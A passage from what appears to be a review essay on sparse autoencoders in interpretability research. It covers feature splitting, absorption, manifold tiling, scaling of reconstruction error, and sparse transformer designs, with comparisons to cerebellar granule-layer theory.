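Another advantage of latents is that SAEs learn them without labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text whose activations often conflicted with the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. By majority vote, three language models classified 25% of a sample of the labels as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. Across all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.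 The researchers also found many of the same mislabelled sentences using logistic regression.

Agreement between training runs would be further evidence, because a random layer can't produce it. For a given direction in 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. If latents keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts, two latents from different runs would generally have a cosine below 0.5, even if both had moved towards the same feature. A much closer match would therefore suggest that both runs had found something in the data.

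The evidence so far suggests that separately trained SAEs do not agree well on features. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. An SAE's latents also change with the size of its dictionary. The tests on artificial data suggest that common features should reappear more reliably than rare ones, since the common ones were those that most SAEs recovered. But even perfect agreement would not show that the language model had learned a feature, because two SAEs trained on a random transformer could both find a latent for the word "tasks".

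## Why do features split when a dictionary gets larger?

A wider SAE adds new latents to those of a narrower one, but it also often replaces a broad latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting could occur because the language model has finer features that the larger dictionary can represent, but it could also result from how SAEs are trained.

### One latent becomes three

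In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered roughly the same strings, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

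Two of the three latents were easy to describe, since one preferred letters and the other digits. The third responded to strings that decode to ordinary text. Unlike the letter latent, the digit latent made another digit less likely to come next. This prediction is correct because the model's input merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

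Other splits also produced features with different effects on the model's predictions. One latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing raised the probability of general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower latent in a larger dictionary, for "the" in machine learning texts, raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters of similar directions, and a small dictionary would represent each cluster with one latent. They also noticed that latents could merge as well as split between dictionaries, so the refinement was more complicated than a tree.

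### Larger dictionaries also find new things

Templeton and colleagues found splitting on a larger scale in the dictionaries they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the SAE with 1 million latents split into two in the 4-million-latent SAE and eleven in the 34-million-latent SAE. But the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

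Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that ever become active). A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of having its own latent. Even the largest SAE, in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live, had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

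Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguished latents that add new information from latents that refine existing ones. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent had to replace old ones rather than be added alongside them.

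One rule of thumb counts a GPT-2 latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in a smaller SAE is below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half as large, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". So small dictionaries miss some features as well as representing others coarsely, and we can't tell from the number of latents alone how much of a dictionary's growth is splitting.

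### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Some of the replacement latents resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, which is hard to explain as simple subdivision. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

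If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, separate latents for "blue" and "square" have a total activation of 2. A combined "blue square" latent points along the diagonal and has an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, but the combined latent reduces a penalty on total activation by about 29% and a penalty on the number of active latents by half. Only a large dictionary has room for combined latents, because ten colours and ten shapes need 100 of them, compared with 20 separate latents.

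A latent for blue squares responds to a conjunction of blue and square, just as a granule cell responds to a conjunction of inputs in the classical theory. A sparsity penalty may therefore push a very large dictionary towards mixed selectivity, although this is an inference from the two theories.

To see how common combined latents are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance of those directions. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given such a list of pieces, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. These results are good reasons to doubt that latents are basic units. But as Shi and colleagues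 point out, the second SAE decomposes the first one's weights, which doesn't show that the language model the first SAE was trained on builds its representation of Einstein from the same pieces.

The penalty can cause features to split even when the data contains no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data consisting of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Although the data had only two true features, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of penalties.

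### Absorption

The same saving can make a latent unreliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs on models that can name the first letter of a word. One latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B responded to words that begin with S, but not to "short", which activated a different latent specific to that word.

This is called feature absorption. It happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Let w₁ be the direction of the general feature and w₂ that of the specific one, again perpendicular and of length 1. The model's activation is w₁ for most S-words and w₁ + w₂ for "short". If the SAE has one latent for each feature, "short" activates both. The SAE can instead change the direction of the specific latent to w₁ + w₂ and switch the general latent off for "short". Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, but the second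 has a lower penalty, by 29% or half, as in the blue square example.

Chanin and colleagues first showed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present.

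In Gemma, the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. But it was about five times as active as the general latent normally is, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the latent's "starts with S" component. The specific latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general latent normally supplies.

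Ordinary splitting is less troublesome than absorption. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase l and one for words starting with a capital L, and a user who finds both can still detect the letter. With absorption, the general latent looks right in every example that activates it, so a user who checks only those examples will miss the cases where it should activate but doesn't. Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measured rates depend on thresholds they set by hand, and all come from the first-letter task.

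One remedy is to train nested dictionaries of several sizes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Matryoshka SAE, in which the latents have a fixed order. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the first group has room for "starts with S" but not for "short", the general latent has to fire on "short" too, because no other latent in the group can supply the "starts with S" direction.

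Nesting seems to help with absorption. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark of seven SAE designs in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run. A neat hierarchy in such an SAE also isn't evidence of one in the model, because the training procedure imposes it.

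### Tiling a circle

The examples so far have involved separate things, such as letters and shapes. Other variables are continuous, such as the direction of a movement or the time of day. For these, a simple calculation predicts splitting even if there are no finer features.

Suppose M units cover a circle evenly, and each is active on an arc of w degrees. The arcs add up to Mw degrees, so every point lies in Mw/360 of them. If exactly k units must be active at each point, then

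w = 360k / M

| Units (M) | Active at once (k) | Coding level (k/M) | Width of each arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 45° |
| 512 | 8 | 1.6% | 5.6° |
| 4,096 | 8 | 0.2% | 0.7° |
| 512 | 64 | 12.5% | 45° |

With 512 units instead of 64, eight narrow units replace each broad one. A researcher who looked at the examples that activate each unit most would see a "north-east" unit split into eight finer directions, even though the circle of directions has no natural divisions. For a two-dimensional variable, such as position on a map, eight times as many units would make the patch each unit covers only about 2.8 times narrower.

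The last row of the table shows why feature splitting rarely comes up in cerebellar theory. Modellers there usually hold the coding level fixed as they add cells, so the new cells are as broadly tuned as the old ones and overlap more. SAE researchers more often fix the number of active latents, so their coding level falls as the dictionary grows. In the cerebellar models, a lower coding level suits functions that change quickly.

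Part of this is arithmetic. In any dictionary of M latents with an average of k active per token, the average latent is active on a fraction k/M of tokens, whatever the features are. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, with fewer than 300 latents active per token, the average live latent was active on at most one token in about 3,400 in the smallest dictionary and one in about 39,000 in the largest. On a single circle, the average can fall only because old latents become narrower. Elsewhere, it can also fall because new latents represent rarer things, and k/M is the same in both cases.

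This suggests that splitting should be weaker if researchers raised k in proportion to M, which would keep the coding level constant. If a latent still split under that condition, that would be better evidence of finer features.

### When tiles crowd out rare features

A feature manifold is a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of along a single direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and saw the latents tile it, each covering an arc. As they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 and then 24, the arcs got shorter and the loss kept falling slightly.

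The penalty also explains why features split. Any point on the circle is a sum of the two nearest latent directions, with positive weights, so four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction. If the two directions are θ radians apart, their total activation, averaged over the arc between them, is tan(θ/2) / (θ/2). This simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, gives 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24, and the minimum is 1. Each extra latent therefore lowers the SAE's penalty slightly, even though it adds no information.

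A small gain on a very common feature may be worth more than a large gain on a rare one. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat training as the problem of sharing out N latents. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and has loss L(nᵢ) if it gets nᵢ latents, and the best dictionary minimises

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ)

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss L on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find about five times as many features. In a simulation with less favorable conditions, with one frequently occurring manifold and many separate features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only three million features.

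It is unclear which case real SAEs are in. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, which would point to the harmful case. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly the firing rates of real latents fall with rank. However, the slopes they measured were 0.57 to 0.74, and in their formula the slope is 1 + α. That would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. The estimate is rough either way, since splitting and absorption change the firing rates.

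Their strongest evidence against the danger comes from features that vary in strength. When the points lay at different distances from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and learned about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This is probably because a latent with a fixed threshold can't stay narrow as inputs get longer. If it covers an arc of 45 degrees for inputs of length 1, it covers 125 degrees for inputs of length 2 and doesn't fire for inputs shorter than 0.92. TopK's moving threshold might avoid this problem, but the experiments used only ReLU and JumpReLU.

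### Curved features in language models

Language models seem to represent some concepts on curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curves for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed gradually too.

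An SAE could represent such a curve with a small group of latents that are all active everywhere on it and together span the space it occupies, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could instead tile the curve, either with latents that hardly overlap (shattering) or with many redundant ones (dilution). On artificial data, capture was best when about four latents were active, and SAEs with a larger budget shifted into dilution.

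They then trained five types of SAE on Llama and selected the latents that best explained each curve. The explained variance kept rising after the number of selected latents was well past the number of dimensions the curve needed, which points to dilution. Individual latents behaved like neurons with tuning curves, each responding smoothly to part of the range. On the curve for years, though, most SAEs also learned latents that were active for years with a particular last digit. Such a latent doesn't cover a single stretch of the line from past to future, so it looks more like a real subdivision based on how people write years.

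A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model represents a continuous variable either. Shi and colleagues cite work by Prieto and colleagues in which compressing twelve correlated but separate features produced a similar circle. If the model represents the months as twelve separate features, then twelve is the correct number of latents, and tiling and subdivision are equivalent.

### Does a dictionary reach the same ceiling as a granule layer?

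At a fixed coding level, the dimension of a random expansion layer levels off as cells are added, because the new cells respond too much like the old ones. For a layer the size of the Qwen SAE, with 5,120 independent inputs and 82,000 on-off units with random weights, the formula gives a dimension of about 28,500 at a coding level of 10%. With only 50 units active, it gives nearly 82,000, because units this sparse are almost uncorrelated. A random layer of this kind is therefore far from leveling off as long as the number of active units stays fixed, so the calculation doesn't support expecting larger dictionaries to level off in the same way.

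Dimension is also the wrong quantity, since an SAE's loss measures how well it rebuilds its input. Returns do diminish on that measure. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues fitted the share of variance that SAEs leave unexplained in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of latents.

| Latents | Unexplained variance, from the fit |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
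| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| no limit | 19% |

Each eightfold increase in dictionary size roughly halves the part that can shrink and does not change the rest. The final 19% is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that a different method couldn't reduce it.

The part of the loss that shrinks as the dictionary grows fits the model of Michaud and colleagues, but the fit doesn't show which of the model's two cases applies. In both cases, this part falls as a power of N, the number of latents. The exponent is α when new latents represent new features and β when they mostly tile old ones. A smooth scaling curve therefore doesn't prove that a larger dictionary has found new features.

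Their model has no constant term, so it can't account for the remaining error. Gao and colleagues needed a constant too, and suggest that activations contain an unstructured component. When they trained SAEs on random noise, error fell with dictionary size with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2. Doubling the dictionary would reduce the error on noise by 3%, and the reducible error on GPT-2 by 16%. Part of the remaining error isn't noise, however, because Engels and colleagues could partly predict an SAE's error from its input. They also found that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly largely the same tokens as smaller ones. The activations may include a dense component, which a sparse dictionary of any size would reconstruct poorly.

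### Telling tiles from real parts

The simplest check is how much the latents overlap. If tiles cover a circle with k active at once, neighbouring tiles share (k − 1)/k of their width, or 87.5% when k is 8, regardless of how many tiles there are. Latents for capital and lowercase letters should have almost no overlap. This check doesn't work if only one latent per variable is active at a time, because tiles then don't overlap either.

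Similar decoder directions are a weaker sign. Neighbours among 64 evenly spaced directions on a flat circle have a cosine of 0.995. Michaud and colleagues looked for such pairs in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found few. Between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against heavy tiling of flat circles, but weaker evidence against tiling of curves that bend through many dimensions, where nearby tiles can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups for colours, days and temperatures from decoder directions, but they could recover them by looking at which latents tended to be active together or to exclude one another.

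Repeated training should also help. A continuous variable has no natural boundaries, so each run could divide it in different places, while a split between letters and digits should reappear. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents in one had a match of at least 0.7 in the other. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that did not reappear were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear. Tiling would produce this pattern, but so would any other arbitrary choice of directions within a subspace.

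The most convincing test is whether the new latents have different effects. The base64 latent for digits meets this test because it changes the prediction in a way the letter latent doesn't. Gradual differences are not enough, because neighbouring tiles on the curve for days would also have slightly different effects. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case of splitting without different effects, found by Braun and colleagues. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for one direction in a model's activations that, after the first token of a text, had no effect on the output, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

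## What happens when an MLP layer is built more like the granule layer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to recover a finished model's units without a list of the correct ones to check against. Researchers can instead change the MLP layers before training. Some have made these layers very wide and allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time. Others have removed most of the connections to each neuron, or designed the layer so that new learning does not overwrite old learning. The classical theory attributes all of these properties to the granule layer, though only the work on preventing overwriting took its ideas from the brain.

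### Wide layers with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains small language models whose MLP layers apply TopK after the ReLU, so each layer's output is a sum of K known directions. The models have five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and their training data is TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

In the paper, M is the width multiplier (the expansion ratio) and K is the number of active neurons, not the fan-in. Every neuron still receives all 256 inputs. The researchers trained 35 models, one for each pairing of seven widths, from M = 1 to M = 64, with five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit).

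The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, roughly follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6%, while doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1.0%. A wider layer can therefore make up for sparser activity. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

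Adding a limit on active neurons to a model that had none requires a larger increase in width. Korznikov and colleagues chose the model with M = 32 and K = 8 for closer study. It reached the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so limiting it to eight active neurons required eight times the width.

The formula has no ceiling, unlike the dimension of a random expansion layer with a fixed coding level. One likely reason is that training sets the input weights, so new neurons don't have to be redundant. Another is that the coding level falls as the layer grows, because the number of active neurons stays fixed. Returns still diminish quickly, because each further 2.6% takes twice as many new neurons as the last.

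### Which change makes neurons readable?

The chosen model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and a coding level of 0.1%. To test how easy its neurons are to interpret, the researchers scored a language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons, much as Heap and colleagues had scored descriptions of latents. For each neuron, the language model had to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

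| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the dense layer eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Limiting the activity raised it by a further 0.20. Sparse activity therefore does more than width to make neurons readable, although width does more to lower the loss.

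The test probably favours neurons that are rarely active. An average neuron in the sparse model fires on about one token in 1,000, so the examples where it is silent will usually be unrelated to what it responds to. A dense neuron may fire weakly on a large share of tokens, a pattern no short description could predict. SAE latents from random transformers also scored well in the tests by Heap and colleagues, mostly by responding to single words. A sparse layer with random input weights would therefore have been a useful control.

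The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable theme for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The themes are looser when a neuron is only weakly active. One neuron responds strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something strange:", but weakly to "that" and "it" in sentences with no surprise.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried a gentler method, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones without forcing any to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without harming the language model's performance. Korznikov and colleagues caution, as Elhage and colleagues did, that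 lower activity can hide a neuron's other meanings instead of removing them.

Readable neurons are more useful if a few of them can explain a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. It kept 96% of that probability with only 11 of its 40,960 MLP neurons switched on, and 20% with only those 11 switched off. For 15 of the 16 prompts the researchers tried, fewer than 50 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12.

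The model may also be able to produce an answer without such a group of neurons. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but the word kept 90% of its probability when they were switched off. The neuron counts also exclude the attention layers, which kept working throughout.

### Neurons that never fire

Very wide, very sparse layers waste some of their neurons. In the model with M = 64 and eight active neurons, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in a million, even though the researchers regularly gave inactive neurons new random weights during training. In the model with M = 32, 3.5% were dead.

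A neuron that never ranks among the K most active has no effect on the output, so gradient descent doesn't change it. Dasgupta and Tosh's random layers had a related problem, and giving each unit its own threshold solved it.

Training with noise can produce sparse activity without dead neurons. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023) trained a network with 10,000 hidden ReLU neurons to reconstruct image data from copies with random noise added. A neuron near its threshold passes on some of the noise, so training pushed the neurons well below their thresholds except when they were needed. More noise led to sparser activity, up to a point.

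The neurons' biases all converged to similar negative values, and the network worked almost as well when the researchers replaced them with one shared bias. They compare the shared bias to inhibitory neurons, including Golgi cells, that set a common level of inhibition for many other neurons. This suggests that a granule layer might not need a finely adjusted threshold for each cell.

### Searching for neurons that are already known

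Since the sparse model's neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could test whether SAEs and transcoders find them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLP layers. Each had 8,192 latents with eight active, the same as the layer itself. The SAE worked from the layer's output and the transcoder from its input.

The transcoder's latents were closer to the true neurons than the SAE's were. For each neuron, the researchers took the direction it adds to the residual stream and found the most similar direction among each model's latents. The average cosine was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. By a simple estimate that is not in the paper, the best of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24. The SAE therefore did better than chance, but its latents were mostly not the neurons, even though its squared reconstruction error was below 4%.

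This is a bad result for SAEs because the layer fits their assumptions. Its output is always a sum of at most eight directions with positive weights, and the dictionary has the right size. Korznikov and colleagues think the transcoder does better because it has to reproduce a computation, which leaves less room for convenient but wrong latents. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other sparsity rules, so its advantage doesn't depend on matching the layer's form exactly.

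The earlier interference estimate suggests a further reason. With eight active neurons in 256 dimensions, the typical error in reading another neuron is √(8/256), or 0.18, so about 19 silent neurons would appear more than half active. The SAE has to distinguish these from the active neurons using only the output, whereas the transcoder can learn the same input weights that determine whether each neuron fires.

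### Compressing the sparse layer

Elhage and colleagues suggested that an ordinary dense layer noisily simulates a larger, sparser one. Korznikov and colleagues built a case where this is true by training a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer with 8,192. The copy was fairly good, with a relative squared error of 7.8%.

When a sparse neuron is active, about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons account for 80% of the dense layer's average activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of each dense neuron's activity. One dense neuron mixes signals for parts of the body, time expressions and the verbs that follow "they", each of which has a separate neuron in the sparse layer.

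The difference between 20 and 150 follows mostly from the layer sizes. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons connects to 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron must connect to 160 sparse neurons on average. The 20 is more informative, because a feature spread evenly over the dense layer would need more than 800 neurons to reach 80%. Each sparse neuron is encoded by a small set of dense neurons, and these sets overlap.

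The dense neurons' weights reflect this mixing. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons that contributed to each dense neuron, counting larger contributors more. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. Sparse neurons that often fire together also tended to share dense neurons, which the researchers compare to feature absorption in SAEs.

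The earlier estimate for superposition, 8k ln m, gives about 580 as the number of dimensions a layer needs to represent 8,192 neurons with eight active at a time. The dense layer has enough, with 1,024, but the MLP output has only 256. This is consistent with the copy succeeding and the SAE failing, although the estimate assumes random directions.

The experiment shows that a dense layer can simulate a sparse one and what the dense layer's neurons look like when it does. Ordinary training may not lead to the same arrangement, because the dense layer learned only to imitate the sparse one, and a layer that learns from text might not have 8,192 clean features to compress.

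### Removing most of the weights

The Sparse Transformer has the granule layer's width and the sparse activity proposed in the classical theory, but not the layer's low fan-in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

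The models started training with all their weights, and the share that could be nonzero shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron ended up with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

Gao and colleagues also kept at least four nonzero weights in every neuron to prevent dead neurons. The match with the granule cell's roughly four inputs is a coincidence. This minimum made the loss worse, and its effect on interpretability was unclear. Activity was much less sparse than in the Sparse Transformer, with about a quarter of the values at each point nonzero. Some limit on activity helped, but a strict limit worsened the tradeoff between performance and interpretability.

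To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that still did it well with every other unit fixed at its average value, and counted the connections in that part. At the same overall loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

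The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have just 41 connections to the whole network.

A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket. The complete model did make this otherwise unexpected mistake, which supports this description of the circuit better than plausibility alone would. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

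### Do the small circuits explain the model?

The search for small circuits can find ones that the model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. On a task about question marks, though, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

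Drori then invented a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that answered correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 units. So removing selected units can apparently create an ability the model did not have.

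Other circuits failed on new examples. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence, and the search used only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Many circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases.

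As Drori says, these problems come from the search method and not necessarily from sparse training. They still weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, since a circuit may be small partly because it uses a shortcut. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which made circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid little.

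In two weight-sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed the strictest version of this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Individual weights usually matter less in dense models, which makes them harder to describe, but the sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with similar effects. This is good independent evidence that sparse wiring makes a model easier to interpret. Even in the sparse models, though, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description.

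### Why sparse wiring is expensive

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both problems as unsolved.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. A graphics processor is built to multiply whole blocks of numbers, so unlike a brain, it saves little by leaving out a connection. On the H100, a common chip for AI, the circuits for dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as the more flexible ones. Gao and colleagues expect a gap to remain even on specialised chips, since the wiring needed to connect any number to any other takes up space.

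The effect on learning is more relevant to cerebellar theory. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that dense wiring works better when an error signal trains the input weights. The transformer results partly match this, since setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size made it worse at predicting code. But widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions. Each neuron then has fewer connections, as in the cerebellar models with a fixed number of synapses. So for a fixed number of nonzero weights, sparse wiring can be better even when those weights are learned.

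The likely explanation is that training also determines which connections are kept. In the cerebellar models, each cell contacts fibres at random. In the earlier example with 7,000 inputs, learning could raise the cosine between a four-input cell's weights and the useful direction only to 0.024. If the inputs' contributions to that direction follow a bell curve, a cell connected to the four inputs that contribute most can reach about 0.08.

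That is still low, so choosing connections can't be the whole explanation. A transformer can also change what the inputs carry, because training adjusts the layers that write to the residual stream. In the sparse models, concepts such as "opening bracket" often had a few dedicated numbers in the stream, so a neuron that needs the concept has to read only those numbers.

If this is right, weight-sparse transformers and granule layers make low fan-in work in opposite ways. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, a randomly wired granule cell does well with four inputs if each fibre carries a mixture of variables. A weight-sparse transformer instead tends to separate the variables and learns which ones to connect. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of results, but it would explain why low fan-in goes with mixed selectivity in the cerebellum and with more readable neurons in the transformer.

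### How sparse codes protect old learning

Neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one because both skills depend on the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A layer in which different inputs activate different units reduces the problem.

Suppose a readout has learned its response to a pattern of activity h. It then learns something about a new pattern, h′, by changing its weights by a small multiple of h′. Relative to the change in its response to the new pattern, its response to the old one changes by

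(h·h′) / (h′·h′)

If the cells are either on or off, this is the fraction of the new pattern's active cells that were also active in the old pattern. For unrelated patterns, it equals the coding level on average, so half of each correction carries over to each old pattern at a coding level of 50%, and a twentieth at 5%, the level in the fly.

Small spillovers can add up if they all go in the same direction. A network that learns about cats and dogs first and ships and trucks later receives thousands of consecutive corrections towards "ship" and "truck". At a coding level of 5%, 20 unrelated patterns that push the same way change an old response as much as one direct correction. A sparse code therefore slows forgetting but does not prevent it, and forgetting also depends on the learning rule.

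Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, modelled both the sparse code and the learning rule on the mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell in their model sums a random tenth of the inputs, and only the most active cells fire. For each example, the model strengthens the connections from the active cells to the output for that example's class and leaves all other connections unchanged. An ordinary classifier would also weaken the connections to the other outputs, and so damage what it had learned about the other classes.

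A model with both the sparse code and the fly's learning rule reached 75% accuracy after learning 20 classes of digits and clothing, two at a time. Replacing the rule with ordinary logistic regression lowered accuracy to 54%. Without the sparse code, accuracy averaged 7% over the two learning rules, hardly better than guessing.

### A cerebellar MLP

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies and colleagues, 2023) starts from Kanerva's memory model and its resemblance to the cerebellum. Its MLP layer uses TopK, has no biases or negative weights, and scales every input and every neuron's weights to length 1. The layer's input weights are trained, whereas Kanerva's addresses and the input weights of Marr's granule cells are fixed.

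They compared it with the fly model and several other methods on Split CIFAR10, which divides ten kinds of small images into five pairs. A network learns one pair at a time and must then tell all ten kinds apart. A network that remembers only the last pair can score at most 20%. Each network in the table had 256 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, an expansion ratio of 39.

| Method | Active neurons | Final accuracy |
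|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU layer | no limit | 21% |
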